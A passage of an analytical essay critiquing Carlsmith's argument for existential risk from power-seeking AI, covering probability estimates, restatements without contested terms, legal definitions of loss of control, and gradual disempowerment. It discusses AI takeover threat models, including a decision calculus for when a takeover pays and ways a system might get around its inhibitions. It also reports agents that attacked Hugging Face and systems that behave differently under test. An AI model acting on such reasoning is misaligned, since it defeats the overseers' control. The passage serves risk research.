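Soares suggests that people also write out what *survival* would require. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and the research culture is competent and takes alignment seriously. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions, the chance of survival is 22.5%. He stresses that these are not his own numbers.

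Soares's version is open to the reverse of his own complaint. Carlsmith points out that humanity might survive without all three conditions. If humanity had even a 10% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, and always survived when all three held, its overall chance of survival would be about 30%. The exercise is still a useful check, because a forecaster who gets 5% for catastrophe one way and 77.5% the other has to work out which conditions are necessary.

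### Evidence on splitting events

Psychologists have found that people's estimates depend on how an event is divided. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, and asked how often each would be the cause. When the researchers removed several branches from the diagram, the share assigned to "all other problems" rose from about 8% to only 14%, when it should have risen to about 47%.

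In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked people for the probability that a randomly selected death in the United States was from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. A second group estimated the probabilities of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

These results support Soares. With six premises, a reader sees six ways for catastrophe not to happen and one way for it to happen, so survival may seem more probable than it should. Scenarios that don't fit any premise are like the missing branches in the diagram, and readers will probably give them too little weight.

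But people also overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), people chose between betting on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red and betting on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, returning the marble each time. They tended to prefer the seven draws, although that bet wins only 48% of the time. By analogy, someone who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe directly may pay too little attention to everything that has to go wrong, and multiplying the probabilities of the premises would correct this. The experiments therefore show that the format affects people's estimates, but not which format gives better forecasts about AI. The participants also hadn't read a long report first, and most of the questions had known answers.

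Carlsmith checked his own estimate by rewriting the argument. His shorter version has three premises:

| Premise | Credence |
|---|---|
| It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| Practically PS-aligned APS systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% |
| Deployed misaligned systems will disempower humans on the scale of an existential catastrophe | 20% |

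The product is 4.6%, so halving the number of premises did not move his estimate toward 12.5%. The three-premise version no longer requires strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the longer version and some others. Its total should be at least 5.1%, and the small shortfall is probably due to rounding.

He also wrote positive versions with three and six premises, in which each premise is a reason why things will turn out fine. For example, he gave a 35% chance that APS systems will not be feasible and, if they are, a 65% chance that safe ones will not be much harder to build. The probability of avoiding catastrophe came to about 95% in both versions. These versions test whether it seems more sensible or modest to give low probabilities to alarming claims. They don't resolve Soares's objection, because only one of the listed reasons still has to be true for humanity to survive. Someone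 who gave each of six reasons a 50% chance would get a 63 in 64 chance of survival.

The agreement between the versions is only weak evidence that Carlsmith avoided the fallacy, because he tried to make his numbers consistent and doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias.

Some reviewers' estimates changed with the format, and in all three cases here, the estimate from more steps was lower. Soares got about 77% from three premises and 69% from six, and thought both were too low. Kokotajlo's six estimates multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%, partly because he was worried about the multi-stage fallacy. The superforecasters' total of 1% is about five times the product of their premise estimates. Some of that difference may come from combining many people's answers, because multiplying the median estimates for each premise may not give the median of their totals.

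### Scenarios outside the premises

The probability that all six premises are true understates the total risk from AI power-seeking, however carefully it is estimated, because catastrophes can happen when one of the premises is false. Carlsmith acknowledges this and calls his total a lower bound. A laboratory might accidentally release a dangerous system that nobody found attractive to deploy, or researchers might build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. A system that doesn't meet the definition of an APS system might also seek power. In the same forum discussion, a commenter objected to treating the probability of all six premises as the whole risk from misaligned, power-seeking AI.

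Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for these scenarios. His numbers give a 44% chance that APS systems become feasible but premise 2 or 3 is false. If all the extra risk comes from those cases, his adjustment implies a 2–5% chance of catastrophe in them. Soares expects more risk from accidental deployment and from surprising violations of some clause in the premises. Carlsmith doubts that such scenarios account for close to half the risk, since nearly every story of AI catastrophe he knows involves strong incentives and a hard alignment problem.

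Lifland also thinks the argument directs people to the wrong question. He worries that the six premises lead readers to imagine one particular AI system, or a small group of them, and ask whether it would take over. He thinks humanity needs to reach a state in which no one, anywhere, deploys an AI system that disempowers people, much as good board game players look for a position that makes winning very likely. His estimates for the premises multiply to 30%, but he would put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35–40%.

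The number of developers can greatly affect the probability of a disaster. If each of 20 developers independently had a 10% chance of deploying a system that caused a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 88%. It would be much lower if all the developers relied on the same safety method, because they would then tend to succeed or fail together.

Carlsmith agrees that the report could have emphasized the need for such a state more. But he thinks that asking how to reach a good future in general would bring in too many other dangers, such as people misusing AI systems that work as intended. A forecaster can address most of Lifland's concern without changing the premises. Premise 4 already covers every deployed APS system, so she should estimate the chance that at least one developer's systems fail badly, rather than the chance that a typical developer's do.

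## Restating the argument without the contested terms

Definitions can change a forecaster's estimate, so it is useful to see how much of the argument remains without the disputed ones. Carlsmith and others have restated it in several ways, each of which needs another explanation for why AI systems would cause a catastrophe.

### Behavior in place of objectives

Carlsmith sketches one version, which he discussed with Christiano, that mentions neither objectives nor planning. It has three premises:

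1. A system brings about outcomes of a certain type in a wide range of complex circumstances.
2. This behavior should generalize to a new circumstance, C.
3. In C, gaining power would promote outcomes of that type.

The conclusion is that we should expect the system to seek power in C. This falls well short of establishing an existential catastrophe, which also requires showing that deployed systems will meet circumstances like C and defending premises 5 and 6 of the original argument.

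The argument now depends mostly on what "generalize" means. Suppose a purchasing system has kept a warehouse stocked through strikes, storms and the bankruptcy of two suppliers. Then a supplier falls behind, and the system can either call another supplier or use a password it has come across to move its own orders to the front of the queue. If "generalize" means only that the warehouse stays stocked, both actions fit the prediction. The system will use the password only if it tends to use whatever works best, including methods it has never used before, and if the password does work best. We can't tell from its record whether it has that tendency or is just very good at ordinary purchasing.

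Critics will probably say that this brings back coherent goals under another name. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* explains why it matters whether a system has coherent goals or only tends to bring about an outcome. Two utility maximizers can come into conflict even when their goals look compatible. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, red cubes could satisfy both, but the two would conflict if there were too little energy for both projects. A system that isn't a coherent agent, however, can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without having an interest in everything that would help.

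Carlsmith finds it plausible that the behavior would generalize if developers had optimized the system across enough circumstances. One likely reason, he notes, is that a general ability to produce some outcome may require something like agentic planning. This brings planning back as an explanation of premise 2, although none of the premises mentions it.

The restated argument no longer requires anyone to decide whether the purchasing system took the password because of a bad objective or a false belief about what its owner allowed. That distinction was very hard to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion. Researchers can instead leave passwords where the system can find them and count how often it takes them. As with other tests, the system may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

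### Doing without "agent"

Hjalmar Wijk examines generalization more closely in *Tabooing ‘Agent’ for Prosaic Alignment*, which tries to describe the alignment problem without relying on agency, goals or optimization. In his very simple picture of machine learning, a developer draws at random from a huge collection of possible models, some more likely to come up than others, until one passes a test. The test can cover only a small fraction of the situations the model will face.

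A model that passes may still fail elsewhere, and Wijk distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a *benign* failure, the model does something random or stupid that has little effect on the world. In a *malign* failure, it acts competently but not as its developers wanted, with potentially catastrophic effects.

A hypothetical example shows why better tests don't simply make models safer. Suppose that 2% of the models a developer might draw behave as intended everywhere, 7% pass the test but flounder in unfamiliar situations, 1% pass but would do something competent and harmful, and the rest fail the test. A broader test then eliminates all the models that flounder but doesn't detect the harmful ones.

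| Model | Share of models that pass the narrow test | Share of models that pass the broad test |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as intended | 20% | 67% |
| Flounders (benign failure) | 70% | 0% |
| Competent and harmful (malign failure) | 10% | 33% |

The broad test more than triples both the developer's chance of getting a good model and the chance of getting a dangerous one. Wijk thinks this is the main difficulty, because the changes that make models generalize robustly look very similar to those that lead to malign failures.

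He also describes a catastrophe with no agent in it. Developers run simulations until they find a robot that clears garbage dumps, then release it at a real one. The robot clears the dump by building tiny self-replicating machines that eat garbage, and these go on to consume the earth. The robot knows only how to build these machines. It doesn't seek power, so Carlsmith's premises would not cover the existential catastrophe it causes. But Wijk himself calls the story contrived, and a critic can fairly ask why a search for garbage-clearing robots would find this design before something like a bulldozer.

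Wijk then reintroduces agency as an empirical hypothesis. He suggests that if the search favors simple models strongly enough, and the test covers a general enough range of situations, a large share of the models that pass will maximize expected utility internally. He calls the hypothesis "hand-wavy" and says there are reasons to doubt it, including that real systems have limited computing power and are part of the world they reason about.

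He would welcome it being true, since it may be easier to predict how a utility maximizer will act in a new situation than how a stranger kind of mind will. A commenter objects that an agent may have reasons to deceive its developers, while a system that isn't an agent probably would not. Developers might respond by selecting against agent-like models. Replying to another commenter, Wijk warns that this might only produce systems that generalize just as broadly but "look a lot weirder".

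### Catastrophe from any source

Carlsmith mentions a more drastic option, which is to stop talking about alignment and discuss only catastrophic unintended behavior, whatever its source. Written out, the argument would be:

1. People will deploy highly capable AI systems.
2. Some of these systems will behave in ways nobody intended and so cause an existential catastrophe.

This version of the argument doesn't use the words "objectives", "planning" or "power", and the catastrophe follows immediately because premise 2 asserts it. But removing those words also removes instrumental convergence, Carlsmith's main reason for expecting a catastrophe.

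Past accidents are a poor substitute. Suppose that over some period there are 100 AI accidents that each do at least $1 billion of damage, and that accidents become ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in damage. We should then expect one accident that does at least $100 billion of damage, and the chance of one that does at least $100 trillion is only about 0.1%. Power-seeking could break this pattern, because people eventually contain most accidents, but a system that resists them might keep doing damage for much longer.

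Anyone who drops power-seeking from the argument therefore needs another mechanism that could let a failure grow past the point where people usually stop it. Examples include Wijk's self-replicating machines and a flaw in software that every hospital, bank and power plant uses. Critics will ask how likely each mechanism is, and answering them will require further premises.

### Legal definitions of loss of control

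Laws can define dangerous AI behavior by its results more easily than arguments can, because a reporting rule can cover an event without evidence that the event is likely. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which include loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The law doesn't define "loss of control" separately or require anyone to establish what the model was trying to achieve.

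The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It treats loss of control as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess, and describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking as possible sources of this risk. A company can therefore consider whether people could still switch a model off without first settling whether the model has misaligned objectives.

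These definitions cover different cases from Carlsmith's. Many small episodes could together reach his $1 trillion threshold without any of them coming close to California's threshold for a single incident. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it would not count as a loss of control that California requires developers to report. It is less clear whether the intrusion would meet California's separate clause about models that deceive their developers to get around controls. The European wording sets no minimum level of harm, but it takes judgment to decide whether people could still "reliably" direct agents that spent days attacking another company.

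After an incident, investigators can apply definitions like these without a theory of what AI systems want. But both documents also require companies to assess risks in advance, which raises the problem of unseen inputs again. An event can also meet either definition without being an existential catastrophe. A model could evade its developer's control, do $2 billion of damage and still be shut down the next day. An argument that starts from such events therefore still needs something like premise 5.

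### Options and incentives

Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* drops the alignment label and asks when a takeover would be a rational choice for an AI system. It restates what he sees as the classic argument for AI risk roughly as follows:

1. People will build AI systems that make plans, carry them out, and care about outcomes far enough in the future for a takeover to help.
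2. Some of these systems will be able to take over the world very easily, in many different ways and with a very high chance of success.
3. Most of them will see at least some benefit in having taken over, compared with their best alternative.
4. With so many methods available, they will find one that is compatible with their inhibitions, such as an aversion to killing.
5. With such a high chance of success, the prospect of failure won't deter them.

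The conclusion is that they will choose to take over. If premise 2 is true, they will very probably succeed. The only step left is then to argue that a successful takeover would be an existential catastrophe.

Premise 4 is based on the idea that a very capable system can get around a rule without breaking it. A system with a rule against killing might find a method that doesn't fit its own definition of killing, or build another system without that rule.

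The last three premises depend heavily on premise 2. Let p be the chance that a takeover succeeds. Let S be the value the system places on success, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the methods required, F the value it places on a failed attempt, and N the value of its best alternative. An attempt is worthwhile when

pS + (1 − p)F > N

or, if the system prefers success to failure, when p is greater than (N − F)/(S − F). The table gives some invented values:

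| System | N | S | F | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants one paperclip and is almost certain it has made one | 99.9 | 100 | 0 | More than 99.9% |
| Wants as many paperclips as possible | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | More than 1% |
| The same, with strong inhibitions about lying and killing | 10 | 40 | 0 | More than 25% |
| The same inhibitions, with a better lawful way to get paperclips | 30 | 40 | 0 | More than 75% |

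The first row comes from Bostrom's example of an AI system that takes over the world to check and recheck that it has made at least one paperclip. According to the essay, this makes sense only if the takeover has practically no downside for the system. Even a 1% chance that people would shut it down and destroy the paperclip would make the plan unattractive.

The value of success also depends on what the system would end up controlling. Someone who would accept a peaceful kingdom might not want it if the only way to take it were to destroy it with nuclear weapons. A system may also have other motives that give it reason not to seek power. The essay imagines someone who wants to make a paperclip but also wants to spend the next week with family, and so has a good reason to skip a month-long campaign of conquest.

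Another weakness of premise 3 is that it refers to "most" motivational systems. The essay borrows a reply from Garfinkel, who observed that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that this is no reason to expect a particular car to break down. The argument depends on how well developers can select the motives they want, which the essay calls an open empirical question.

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith turns the framework into a list of ways to prevent a takeover. Developers can use *motivation control*, such as the inhibitions in the third row of the table, or *option control*, such as the better alternative in the fourth. He compares this to how societies prevent crime, both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. He thinks alignment work has focused too much on the extremes, where developers either trust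 a system with any amount of power or assume its motives are as bad as possible. This largely answers the complaint that alignment is not a yes-or-no matter.

Other objections still apply. The framework requires a system to be coherent enough to carry out a plan it has chosen rather than abandon it for another priority. This is a much weaker requirement than the axioms of expected utility, but it still has to be shown. The system must also care about outcomes over a long enough period. A takeover would not help a system fetch coffee within five minutes if the takeover took longer than that. The 2024 essay calls this part of the classic argument weak. Carlsmith added in 2025 that a long time horizon might arise by accident, for example if training left a system with an idea of harmlessness that included preventing harm in the distant future.

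The framework also assumes that systems judge their chances fairly accurately. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had nothing to gain from it and did so because they misunderstood how the grader worked. A system that puts its chance of a successful takeover at 90% when the true figure is 5% may attempt one. It will probably fail, but failed attempts can also do a lot of damage. The essay allows readers to relax this assumption, but they then need to know a system's mistakes as well as its motives to predict what it will do.

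In a comment on the 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett objects that even an easy takeover might not be worthwhile. An AI system that wants paperclips could sell its labor and buy an enormous number of them. A war would be wasteful, and other AI systems would have their own reasons to resist. Another commenter answers that premise 2 already accounts for the waste and resistance, because it states that a takeover would be very easy. Barnett replies that a system could have a high chance of taking over successfully and still end up one paperclip worse off. Even if p is 1, the system will attempt a takeover only if S is greater than N, and he expects peaceful trade to make N very high. He therefore objects to premise 3, and says he doesn't think he is disputing premise 2.

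By 2025, Carlsmith had come to think that existing AI agents met many of the conditions concerning agency and motivation. But he considered it "much less clear" that their incentives would favor seeking power, even if they were superintelligent, and he acknowledged that some of his earlier work had left instrumental convergence too vague. He also described a broader danger than one system that could easily take over, in which humanity keeps its power only because AI systems choose not to take it or because people keep succeeding in restricting their options. He thinks this situation will be much harder to avoid if AI development continues. It would be a vulnerability but not yet a catastrophe, much as many countries have armies that could overthrow the government but never do.

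### Losing power without a takeover

Barnett concedes that his comment doesn't address a lawful and peaceful process in which people hand control to AI systems over time. Jan Kulveit and colleagues make this the center of their argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In outline:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they depend on human labor and thinking.
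2. As AI systems replace that labor and thinking, both kinds of influence will weaken.
3. These institutions may then drift away from what people want, and AI systems may pursue whatever the institutions reward more effectively than people did.
4. Drift in one institution will make drift in the others worse.
5. People may permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them, perhaps even to meet their basic needs, which would be an existential catastrophe.

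This argument doesn't rely on agentic planning or misaligned power-seeking. Every AI system involved could be practically PS-aligned and do exactly what its owner asked. The argument relies instead on assumptions about institutions. For example, a government that depends on income taxes has a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed. If it came to depend on taxing a few AI companies, that reason would be much weaker, even if the voting rules stayed the same.

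If organizations handed AI systems 5% of people's remaining decisions each year, after 50 years people would be making only about 8% of the decisions they made at the start. Nobody would have to choose that result, and no single year would look like a takeover. A company that refused might lose business to competitors, so its owners might have good reasons to hand over more decisions at every step.

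Critics will probably answer that a slow process leaves time to correct it. People would still own companies, vote and pass laws, and AI advisers could warn them that they were losing influence. If AI systems did what people asked, people could ask them to give the decisions back. This is a strong reply, especially to the claim that the loss would be permanent. A defender can say that even if every company's AI system served its owner faithfully, competition might keep any one owner from taking decisions back. That explains why the process could be hard to reverse, but not why governments could never agree to reverse it.

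Kulveit and colleagues also use the concept of alignment, since they describe institutions as more or less aligned with human interests. An institution that lapses once is therefore not in the same class as one that ignores people altogether. But an economy has no designer whose intentions could serve as a standard. Someone has to decide whose interests count, and how much influence people can lose before they are disempowered.

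If premise 5 is true, existential catastrophe follows, but a different one from Carlsmith's. His estimate excludes scenarios that don't center on misaligned power-seeking, so someone who finds gradual disempowerment convincing should count it as an additional risk, not as support for his premises. The two risks can't simply be added together, because a world that had already handed most decisions to AI systems might be easier to take over, and some of the same failures of government could lead to both.

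*AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* tries to assume even less. Its case for concern does not invoke agency, goal-directedness or reasoning about consequences, and is meant to apply equally to computer emulations of human minds. The case relies on the power that humans would gain, temporarily or permanently, by developing AI, and on what happened when human power grew quickly in the past. Instead of assuming agency, it assumes that AI resembles those earlier increases in power. Critics can answer that humanity survived all of them. The history may be a good reason to pay attention to AI, but an argument for existential catastrophe has to explain why AI would be worse.

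### Where the objections return

The table shows what happens to four of the main objections in each restatement.

| Objection | Behavior only | Catastrophe only | Options and incentives | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is not a yes-or-no matter | Disappears, since tendencies come in degrees | Becomes a dispute about how much damage counts | Mostly disappears | Becomes a dispute about how much lost influence counts |
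| Nobody can check behavior on unseen inputs | Returns in the word "generalize" | Returns in any forecast | Returns as uncertainty about what the system values | Becomes uncertainty about how institutions will change |
| AI systems may lack coherent goals | Returns if "generalize" means using whatever works best | Disappears | Returns in a weaker form, as carrying out plans and caring about later outcomes | Disappears |
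| The prediction is true by definition | Returns if "generalize" already includes seeking power | Returns in full | Returns if "very easily" already means "worth doing" | Returns if "aligned" institutions are simply those that need people |

The objection about coherent goals disappears completely only in versions of the argument without the prediction that AI systems will try to take power. Anyone who keeps that prediction has to defend some claim, in whatever terms, about how persistently AI systems pursue outcomes. Every version still requires forecasting behavior in new situations, because that need comes from making a prediction about the future and not from Carlsmith's vocabulary.
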